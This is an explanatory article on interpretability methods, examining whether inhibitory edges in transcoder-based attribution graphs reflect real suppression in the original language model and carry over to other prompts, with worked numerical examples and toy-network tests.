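# Inhibitory Edges in Attribution Graphs: Do They Hold in the Original Model and on Other Prompts?

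## How an attribution graph records suppression

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one piece of output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate next words. The number on each edge shows how much one node raised or lowered another. The AI company Anthropic developed the current form of the method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Outside researchers can draw the same graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters with the free library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

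Some edges in an attribution graph are negative, or inhibitory. Researchers interpret such an edge as suppression, meaning that one concept makes another less active. Several explanations of why a model refuses a request, or fails to, depend on this interpretation. But the graph describes a substitute model that imitates the original, and it covers only one prompt, so the suppression may not occur in the original model or recur on other prompts.

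### The model underneath

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total at a token's position the residual stream, and they speak of layers reading from it and writing to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers added. Attribution graphs rely on the fact that this sum can be separated into each layer's contribution. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

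The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads. A head computes an attention pattern, which is how heavily the current position draws on each earlier one, and copies a transformed version of the activations at those positions to the current one. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear, so doubling the activations at the earlier positions doubles what arrives.

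Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work within one position. Each MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the MLP adds a weighted mix of the results back to the stream. Neurons are hard to use for explaining a model because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often stand for a recognisable concept.

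### Transcoders

One way to get such features is to train a transcoder, a sparse network that reproduces the output of a model's MLP layer from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace circuits with transcoders, and its version is the simplest to describe. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a constant, with any negative result replaced by zero. The feature contributes its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the output. The sum of these contributions from all the features, plus another constant, is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output.

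Training penalises the squared difference between the imitation and the real output. It also penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that appears to be for Polish and similar surnames. Its largest direct inputs come from tokens such as "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko".

The sparse autoencoder, an older tool for finding features, learns to reproduce its own input. It shows which concepts are present at some point in the model but not how one leads to another, because a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through all the MLP's neurons, whose response changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the effect passes through the transcoder's features instead. These features seem no harder to interpret than an autoencoder's. In a blind rating of 50 random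 features of each kind from a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

Anthropic's graphs use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often repeat and amplify the same concept over many layers. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition, while a single cross-layer feature can cover them all, which makes graphs shorter and easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest transcoder for each model, an average of 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku, and all other features were at zero.

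Researchers dispute whether transcoders are the best substitute for an MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that in late layers a substantial fraction of the active features closely match single neurons of the original MLP. The remaining features varied more between training runs. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP and recovered fine-grained concepts better, but a pruned set of the model's own neurons was a more faithful replacement. These recent results make it harder to treat a transcoder feature as a part of the original model.

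### Building the local replacement model

The first step is to replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder, keeping the original attention layers. The resulting replacement model is a rough copy of the original, and small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest cross-layer transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy prompts, where the original's confidence was above 80%.

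The second step corrects this for one prompt at a time. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record each MLP's input and output at each position. They then subtract the transcoder's output for the same input from the MLP's output, and add the difference back in as a constant. Each constant appears in the graph as an error node, which represents the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An error node has outgoing edges because that part still affects later layers. Its value is fixed from the original run, so it has no incoming edges and the graph doesn't show what produced it.

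Apart from the features themselves, only normalisation and the computation of attention patterns are still nonlinear. In normalisation, the model divides a vector by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. In the third step, researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Information still travels between positions along the recorded attention pattern, but no feature can change where the model attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this leaves out why a head attended to one position and not another.

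The result is the local replacement model. "Local" means that it is specific to one prompt, because the error terms, attention patterns and normalisation factors would differ on another. On that prompt, its activations and outputs exactly equal those of the original model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, build the same kind of model for Qwen-3, a family of open models, using per-layer transcoders, so the method does not require cross-layer transcoders.

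### The weight of an edge

All the routes between one feature and a later one are now linear, and that makes the edge between them easy to define. For a source feature s and a target t,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The weight answers a simple question: if the source's activation rose by one unit, by how much would the summed input to the target change, counting only routes that pass through no other feature? To compute it, one follows the source's decoder vector along every such route, straight up the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads, and takes the dot product of what arrives with the target's encoder vector.

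In the simplest case, the two features are at the same token position with no attention in between, and the weight is the dot product of decoder and encoder. Dunefsky and colleagues stressed this case because the weight then depends only on the trained vectors. The prompt has an effect only through a(s). For routes through attention heads, the prompt's attention pattern also scales the weight.

Feature activations are never negative, so the sign of an edge between two features comes entirely from the weight. An edge is inhibitory when the source's output, as it reaches the target, points against the direction the target responds to.

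A feature's summed input, called its pre-activation, equals the sum of its incoming edges plus the encoder's constant, if there is one. This equality holds wherever the nonlinear parts are frozen in this way. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on it for a model that takes images as well as text. The feature is active if its pre-activation is above a threshold. Anthropic's features use JumpReLU, which leaves a pre-activation above the threshold unchanged and sets anything below it to zero.

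Logits are also targets, but they have no threshold. Hanna and Ameisen measure each logit relative to the vocabulary average, so a negative edge onto a logit in their graphs means that the source lowers that token's logit relative to the average.

A raw graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. They score each node by its influence on the output over all paths, keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total influence, and then prune the edges between those nodes more lightly. Ameisen and colleagues' code computes the scores from absolute values, so pruning treats a strong inhibitory edge the same as an equally strong positive one. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would exclude inhibition from the score. Finally, researchers sort features with related roles into feature groups by hand,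 preferring members whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

### Three things called inhibition

People use the word "inhibition" for three different situations, and the graph records each differently. An invented example separates the two that concern features.

Suppose a model has a "can't answer" feature that leads it to say it doesn't know. The feature has a threshold of 1.0. On any prompt in chat format, other features supply +3.0 and an error node adds +0.2. A "familiar name" feature connects to "can't answer" with a weight of −0.5, and "can't answer" connects to the logit of "I", the first word of an apology, with a weight of +2.0. These numbers are made up for illustration.

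| Activation of "familiar name" | Its edge onto "can't answer" | Pre-activation | Activation of "can't answer" | Edge from "can't answer" to "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | +6.4 |
| 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | +3.4 |
| 5.0 | −2.5 | 0.7 | 0 | none |
| 7.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 | 0 | none |

When the name is somewhat familiar, the inhibitor contributes −1.5 and the feature stays active at 1.7. The graph shows both nodes and the negative edge between them, so a reader can see that the default input outweighed the inhibitor. In the pruning score, the inhibitor counts for 1.5 out of 4.7, or about a third of the feature's input.

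When the name is very familiar, the edge would be −3.5, the pre-activation falls to −0.3, and the feature switches off. An attribution graph ordinarily includes only active features, so it omits both the "can't answer" node and the −3.5 edge into it. The same happens in the row with −2.5, where the pre-activation of 0.7 is above zero but below the threshold. A standard graph therefore shows inhibitory edges into a feature only when the feature stays active despite them. A fully suppressed feature is missing from the graph, and it is hard to notice among the millions of features that are inactive for uninteresting reasons.

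Lindsey and colleagues found both cases in graphs of Haiku, where the "can't answer" features were either inactive or just less active when the question was about a famous person.

In the last column, the familiar name lowers the support for "I" from 6.4 to 3.4, although no negative edge runs from the name to that logit. The drop is a knock-on effect, meaning one that reaches its target through at least one intermediate feature, in this case "can't answer". To find it, a reader has to follow the negative edge from the name to "can't answer" and then the positive edge from "can't answer" to "I".

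The remaining situation is a negative edge directly onto an output logit. When the 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, it assigns 65% probability to "basketball". Features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. These negative edges lower the score of one candidate word without switching off any concept inside the model. Even without them, "football" would have become less probable, because "basketball" became more probable and the probabilities must add up to one.

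An attribution graph can omit a strongly suppressed token, even though a logit, unlike a feature, has no threshold below which it vanishes. By default, the library of Hanna and colleagues traces only the logits of the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, so the graph doesn't record the suppression of any token outside that set.

A negative edge onto a logit is weak evidence that the model has rejected the word. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that are typically active just before a certain token yet have strong negative weights to that token. One of them lowers the logit for "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely answer. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but say they don't know.

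In the same papers, "inhibiting" a feature can also mean an intervention by the experimenters. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, and steering sets it to a chosen multiple of its normal value, which may be negative. These interventions test for suppression and should not be confused with it.

### Two kinds of refusal

"Refusal" also has two meanings. Lindsey and colleagues use it both when a model turns down a request because answering would be harmful and when it declines to answer a question because it doesn't know. The features involved are different for the two cases. Harmful requests activate "harmful request" features, which collect input from features for many specific kinds of danger. Questions about unknown people activate the "can't answer" features, which also respond when the model corrects a false premise.

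Haiku's refusals of harmful requests very often start with "I", and so does its apology for not recognising an invented sportsman, so the two are easy to mix up. A graph traced back from that first word can lead to either group of features. If researchers show that a familiar name suppresses "can't answer", they have learned something about when the model admits ignorance, but not what would stop it from refusing a dangerous request, which usually matters more for safety.

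### From the graph to the model, and to other prompts

The local replacement model's outputs match the original model's exactly because error terms make up whatever difference there is. The outputs would match even if the transcoders were poor, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges from it further out.

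Saying that the familiar name suppressed "can't answer" means that the feature's activation would have been 3.2 instead of 1.7 without the name. This follows by arithmetic in the local replacement model, but checking it in the original model requires turning down the name feature and measuring the effect. Whether the suppression occurs in the original model is therefore a question of mechanistic faithfulness, which is Ameisen and colleagues' term for how similarly the two models respond to the same perturbation.

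A graph can be right about the original model on one prompt and still be a poor guide to other prompts. Part of the −0.5 in the example could run through attention heads, and that part would change with the attention pattern. On another prompt, the name feature might be barely active, or a different feature might play the same role. The default input might also be 5.0 instead of 3.0, and an inhibitor that was decisive before would then hardly matter. Lindsey and colleagues offer their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect, but cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

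## What the construction guarantees about a negative edge, and what it leaves out

Researchers can predict some results from how attribution graphs are built, without an experiment. A direct negative edge will almost always pass the usual test in the original model, because the test repeats the calculation that defined the edge. Other kinds of suppression either never appear in the graph or count toward its scores with their sign removed.

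### Why direct edges pass the usual test

To test a negative edge, researchers turn down the source feature in the original model and measure the target. Ameisen and colleagues do this with constrained patching. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. Then they change the source feature's contribution to those outputs, hold the outputs at the new values up to a chosen layer, and let only the later MLPs respond. They keep the attention patterns from the normal run.

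The simpler method of adding the feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs could count an effect twice. A cross-layer feature may write to layers 2 and 3, while in the original model the output of layer 2 partly causes the output of layer 3.

In the invented example from the previous section, "familiar name" has an activation of 3.0 and an edge of −1.5 onto "can't answer", whose pre-activation is 1.7. Suppose the patch ends at the layer where "can't answer" reads its input, and that normalisation stays fixed as well. Let x be the vector that "can't answer" reads, e its encoder vector, and d what arrives from the name feature per unit of activation. If researchers ablate the name feature, the new pre-activation is

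(x − 3.0d) · e = x · e − 3.0(d · e) = 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2

The term 3.0(d · e) is the edge, so the target must rise by 1.5. Steering the name feature to −1 times its normal value doubles the rise and brings the target to 4.7. Any two vectors with this dot product would produce the same numbers, even if the model used neither.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They write that, with attention frozen, direct interactions between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed in steering experiments", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patch ends at the target's layer. If the patch ends at layer 5 and the target reads at layer 9, the MLPs in layers 6 to 8 can still add to the effect or cancel it. The same reasoning applies to a negative edge onto a logit. A patch that runs through the last layer fixes every MLP output, so it doesn't test how the model responds.

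The informative test is whether the change in the feature affects the output as predicted. In the example, "can't answer" has a weight of +2.0 onto the logit for "I", so if the feature rises by 1.5, that logit should rise by 3.0. The original model has no "can't answer" feature, only MLP neurons whose combined output the transcoder imitates, so the logit will rise as predicted only if those neurons respond to the changed input as the transcoder does. The rise in the logit is therefore evidence about the original model, while the rise in "can't answer" is almost none.

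Results also depend on the patching method. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, which recomputes the features inside the patched range and so includes knock-on effects there. But the transcoders recompute these features, so those effects are still predictions of the replacement model. Iterative patching also accumulates errors because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

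Even a confirmed knock-on effect can be a fairly coarse result. Ameisen and colleagues typically perturb whole groups of features and check only the direction of the change. They also try several end layers for the patch and use the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to get a result in the predicted direction.

### Suppressed features are missing

All these tests require a target in the graph, but a fully suppressed feature is missing from it. The library by Hanna and colleagues leaves the feature out before pruning, so looser pruning thresholds won't bring it back. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand, but only if they already suspect it is involved. Ameisen and colleagues regret this, because a main attraction of the method is that people can use it to explore a model without a hypothesis.

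Their solution was to compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and look at features active on at least one of the two. This is how they found the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. However, the search misses any suppressed feature that neither prompt activates. For example, neither name would activate a feature for dangerous requests, so this comparison couldn't reveal that something was suppressing one.

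A feature that is active on only one prompt of a pair is also only a candidate, because it may be inactive on the other prompt simply because nothing there excites it. A pre-activation of −0.3 could come from +3.2 of support and −3.5 of inhibition, or from −0.3 of inhibition and no support. Removing the inhibitor switches the feature on only in the first case.

Hanna and colleagues' library can trace the difference between two logits, which helps to explain why the model preferred one word to another. This doesn't solve the problem, because the graph still includes only features that were active on that one prompt.

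Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating features to look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active, which needs no second prompt. Ablating each active feature separately would take roughly 1,760 runs on a 20-token prompt in their 18-layer model, which has about 88 active features per token. That is feasible for one prompt, and the open library already returns all feature activations after an intervention. But the search would miss a feature held inactive by two inhibitors when either one is enough. If "can't answer" had 3.2 of support and two inhibitors of −3.0 each, removing one would raise its pre-activation only to 0.2, still below the threshold of 1.0, so researchers would have to ablate both together.

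Another approach is to trace the change between two runs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a model detects a concept vector injected into it. The method increases the injection from zero to full strength and adds up the effects along the way, so the scores reflect the full nonlinear change. A feature that starts active and ends inactive can therefore have a score, which it couldn't in a standard graph of the final run. This method's graph covers only what the injection changed, so it can't explain suppression that was already present without it.

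Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, dealt with the same problem when scoring individual weights. Their model was a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, and they used a transcoder for its MLP. A linearised score treats the target's on-or-off state as fixed, so any weight into an inactive feature scores zero, including the weight that switched the feature off. They instead computed what the target's activation would have been without the weight:

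Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − s·w)

Here f is the target's activation, f_pre is its pre-activation, and s·w is the source's activation times the weight. In the familiar-name example, where support is 3.2 and the threshold is 1.0, the two scores are:

| Activation of "familiar name" | Contribution to "can't answer" | Linearised score | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
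| 5.0 | −2.5 | 0 | −3.2 |
| 7.0 | −3.5 | 0 | −3.2 |

The linearised and counterfactual scores agree while the target stays active. If the inhibitor switches the target off completely, the linearised score drops to zero, but the counterfactual score still measures the suppression correctly. However, the counterfactual score must be calculated for every inactive target that an active source might be suppressing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder has 30 million features, that would be a very large number of source-target pairs.

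### Influence scores ignore the sign

For features that do appear in the graph, the pruning scores ignore the sign of each edge. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues put the absolute values of all the edge weights into a matrix and divide each target's inputs by their total so that they add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of A are the strengths of direct connections, those of A² cover paths with one intermediate node, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges' shares, and B adds up all the paths between two nodes. A node's score is its influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities.

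Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero has inputs of +6, −5 and +1, so its activation is 2. The absolute values of the inputs sum to 12.

| Input | Share using absolute values | Share with negative edges set to zero | Target's activation without this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 50% | 86% | 0 |
| −5 | 42% | 0% | 7 |
| +1 | 8% | 14% | 1 |

Taking absolute values gives the inhibitor a large share, which is appropriate because removing it would raise the target from 2 to 7. But inputs of +6, +5 and +1 would have the same shares, even though they give an activation of 12. Setting negative edges to zero gives the inhibitor no share, so it may be pruned from the graph.

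Keeping the signs and dividing by the net input of 2 would give shares of 300%, −250% and 50%, and the shares would grow without limit as the net input approached zero. Absolute values are a reasonable choice for deciding which nodes to keep, but the resulting scores can't show whether a node raised or lowered the output.

Ignoring signs matters more along longer paths. Suppose a source provides 50% of an intermediate feature's input by absolute value, and the intermediate feature provides 40% of a logit's. The source's influence along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, whatever the signs of the two edges. If both edges are positive, the source raises the logit. If both are negative, the source also raises the logit, because it suppresses a feature that suppresses the logit. If only one is negative, the source lowers the logit.

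A reader can work out the sign of a single path by following its edges, but a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of edges, and two nodes may be connected by many paths with different signs. Influence sums absolute values, so paths of +0.2 and −0.2 give an influence of 0.4 even though they cancel in the linear model. Ameisen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between influence and the absolute value of ablation effects, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph predicts the right direction.

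Later work follows the same convention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed quantity but selects features by its absolute value. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces effects between a model's hidden states instead of transcoder features, also prunes edges by absolute value, separately for each pair of layers. The ranking matters a lot because pruning removes most of a graph. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model, merging and pruning reduce the median graph for an image feature from about 1.4 million edges to about 16,000.

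*CIRCUS* (2026) tests how much a graph depends on the pruning thresholds. The method prunes the same graph under several settings and scores each edge by the fraction of settings in which it survives. If a negative edge scores 1, its presence in the pruned graph doesn't depend on which of those thresholds a researcher picks. But all the settings start from the same raw graph, so the score doesn't show whether the original model contains the suppression, and the method can't recover an inactive feature.

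### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

One way to avoid the limits of a single graph is to look directly at the weights between features. At a single token position, the weight between two features is the dot product described earlier, called the virtual weight, V. For a cross-layer feature, V uses the sum of the decoder vectors that the source writes before the target's layer. V is defined even when both features are inactive, so in principle a list of large negative virtual weights would show which features can suppress which others, apart from effects that pass through attention.

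Many large virtual weights don't mean anything. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and unrelated features end up with non-zero weights between them, called interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

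Turner and colleagues found that, in their one-layer model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes it worse. This example involves only tokens and outputs, so a bad transcoder can't be the cause.

Negative weights are especially hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues trained a small network to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one version, the features were split into two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The likely reason is that such weights don't increase the network's error. The network's last step turns negative values into zero, so an absent feature pushed below zero is still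 correctly output as zero. A large negative weight can therefore connect two features even when the target has no positive input for the source to cancel.

The usual way to remove interference is to give more weight to pairs of features that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two such scores, both averaged over a large body of text. For a source i and a target j with activations a_i and a_j,

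ERA = E[1(a_j > 0) · a_i] · V

TWERA = (E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]) · V

E is the average, and 1(a_j > 0) is one when the target is active and zero otherwise. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average strength of the direct connection when the target is active. Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active.

If the two features are never active together, both scores are zero, however large V is. This removes a lot of interference, but it also removes every inhibitor that always switches off its target. For example, an inhibitor with a weight of −10 that always switches off its target scores zero, while one with a weight of −0.5 that leaves its target active gets a negative score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA "does not handle inhibition well".

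The two explanations are also hard to separate in their data. They sampled 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Large negative weights stood out among the pairs that were never active together, which either interference or successful inhibition would produce. Inhibition can't explain the many very large positive weights that also went unused, so at least some of the interference is probably real.

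The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA can diverge considerably from the transcoder's own weights for this reason. A dataset with few harmful requests, for example, will give little information about connections between features that are active mainly on such requests.

For inhibition, restricting the set of features works better than restricting the pairs. To study two-digit addition in Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This filter keeps a strong negative weight even if its two features are active on different prompts. The same approach might work for refusal if the prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, but refusal is much harder to cover completely than addition.

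Turner and colleagues estimated each weight's effect on the output, which they call its effectiveness. For weights into features, they used the counterfactual score so that inhibition would count. Negative weights made up about 30% of the total effectiveness in their model (1.59 out of 5.21).

One feature in that model is active on newlines in repetitive code, such as lists of declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and attention supplies an almost exactly opposite position signal, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Newlines and other whitespace characters get similar amounts of support through attention, but the other whitespace characters have strong negative weights onto the feature, so they need much more support to activate it. A researcher who looked only at positive weights would get this feature wrong, because those weights seem to suggest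 that it responds to position.

Scoring weights by effectiveness reduces the interference problem but doesn't solve it. Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the model's average prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (its loss was about 3.4), and this worked much better than removing the smallest weights. Negative weights from features to logits were the exception. Tens of millions of useful weights still remained, even though the model had only one layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that researchers need a better set of features more than better scores for the weights.

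Other researchers try to prevent interference during training by making most of a transformer's weights zero or by limiting the connections between transcoder features. Turner and colleagues cite Drori, who replicated the sparse-transformer work and found that the resulting circuits can be small and easy to interpret but still unfaithful to the model's computation.

### Suppression through normalisation

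A feature can also weaken another without any negative weight between them. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so anything that makes the stream larger weakens every other signal in it. The graph holds that size fixed, so this effect has no edge. It likewise holds attention patterns fixed, so a feature that draws attention away from a token has no negative edge for doing so.

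Suppose the residual stream is a vector of length 4 whose dot product with a target feature's encoder is 8. Dividing by the length gives the target a pre-activation of 2.0. If another feature adds a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to both the stream and the encoder, the length becomes 5 and the pre-activation falls to 1.6, although the edge from that feature to the target is zero.

An edge can even have the wrong sign. If the added vector has a small positive dot product of 0.5 with the encoder, the edge is 0.5 / 5 = +0.1. The pre-activation is then 8.5 / 5 = 1.7, which is still below the 2.0 it would be without the feature. The graph would show weak excitation where the overall effect is suppression. A steering test that lets the model recompute its normalisation could therefore show suppression that the graph doesn't predict.

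Models may use this effect to clear out old information. Heimersheim and Turner found that the residual stream grows exponentially across layers in several families of open models. They conjectured that a layer can drown out old information by writing new information at a larger scale, without writing the negative of the old. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model. They suspect fixed normalisation is why the local replacement model often badly mispredicts the size of an intervention's effects even when it gets their direction roughly right.

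## Tests on networks whose wiring is known

A direct negative edge will nearly always pass a steering test, whether or not the original model contains the suppression. Networks with a known mechanism allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the graph with that mechanism. Researchers set the weights of some of these networks by hand. Others are trained networks that someone has already reverse-engineered or whose connections come from biology.

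### A two-step computation reduced to one step

Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps. To show this, they built a small network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

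e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The four values sum to 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The true circuit therefore runs from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and then to i.

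Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second layer read only the directions for e, f, g and h and was active only when the answer was true, as in the real network. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer, and eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them covered the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal.

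This learned circuit also contains suppression that the network lacks. The features for equal pairs have negative weights to the final output, where they cancel the positive contributions of other features. A reader of the graph would conclude that "c equals d" suppresses the answer. In the real network, every connection from the first layer to i is positive, and when c equals d the sum does not exceed the threshold. The negative weights may come partly from the training setup, which rescaled the outputs so that below-average values became negative.

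The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. The standard penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, while four separate features writing one vector each would have a total length of 4. Some transcoders keep a fixed number of the most active features instead, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty. Lange and colleagues proposed adding up the lengths for each layer separately. A commenter who had tried this on transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the penalty's exact form may not be the main cause of the shortcut.

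Another commenter pointed out that one MLP layer could compute this function correctly, and asked whether it matters if the transcoder does so. Lange and colleagues replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how this particular network computed its answer, which it did in two steps. Another objection was that the example needed inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, such as values between −1 and +1, because a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The reply was that this would be a useful test but that faithfulness requires more, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. Wrong predictions matter most for deciding whether a suppression mechanism carries over to other prompts.

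### What a missing step does to a negative edge

A collapsed step can turn a knock-on effect into a direct edge. In the running example, "familiar name" at 3.0 lowers "can't answer" by 1.5 and, through it, the logit for "I" by 3.0. A cross-layer transcoder that skipped "can't answer" could represent this as a direct edge of −3.0 from the name to "I", or −1.0 per unit of activation. The graph would be correct about the size of the effect on this prompt but would give the wrong mechanism, and its predictions would fail elsewhere:

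| Support for "can't answer" | Activation of "familiar name" | Change in the "I" logit, two-step circuit | Change predicted by the direct edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3.2 | 5.0 | −6.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

In the second row, the name switches "can't answer" off. In the last row, "can't answer" is already below its threshold of 1.0, so the name has nothing to suppress. A researcher who saw only the direct edge would expect the name to suppress "can't answer" on both prompts.

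Collapse can also hide inhibition completely. If a path to a logit has two negative edges and the transcoder skips the feature between them, the graph would show a single positive edge.

Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what an earlier layer passes to a later one to distinguish a real middle step from a single feature that several layers build up together. The behaviour should survive if the layers only add to the same feature, but if the later layer needs the earlier layer's result, the behaviour should break, as it does in their toy network.

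### Inhibition that comes from repeated data

Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism that the network doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each output depends only on the corresponding input. A transcoder trained on varied data learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then repeated one data point until it made up about 5% of the training data. Its first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned a new feature for that whole point, because one active feature is sparser than three. The ordinary features for those three inputs also stopped activating on the repeated point.

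A feature that is active when only x₁ is 1, but inactive when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, must have an inhibitory (negative) weight from x₂ or x₃, as in ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃). On an input where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.4, a graph would show x₂ contributing −0.2 to this feature for x₁, although x₁ and x₂ don't interact in the original network.

Olah mostly fixed this by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the feature for the repeated point, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobian perfectly would be right for real models, where features share neurons.

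### Greater-than in GPT-2

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on a real language model, GPT-2 small. It used a task whose mechanism Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly reverse-engineered in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The 2023 study found MLP neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote those above it, so the known mechanism includes suppression of output logits.

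Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely tokens, then calculated how each feature would affect every two-digit ending for about 100 starting years.

On the original prompt, the results broadly agreed with the known mechanism. An important feature in layer 8 lowers the logits for endings up to about 12 and raises those for higher endings. Another strongly suppresses endings below about 15.

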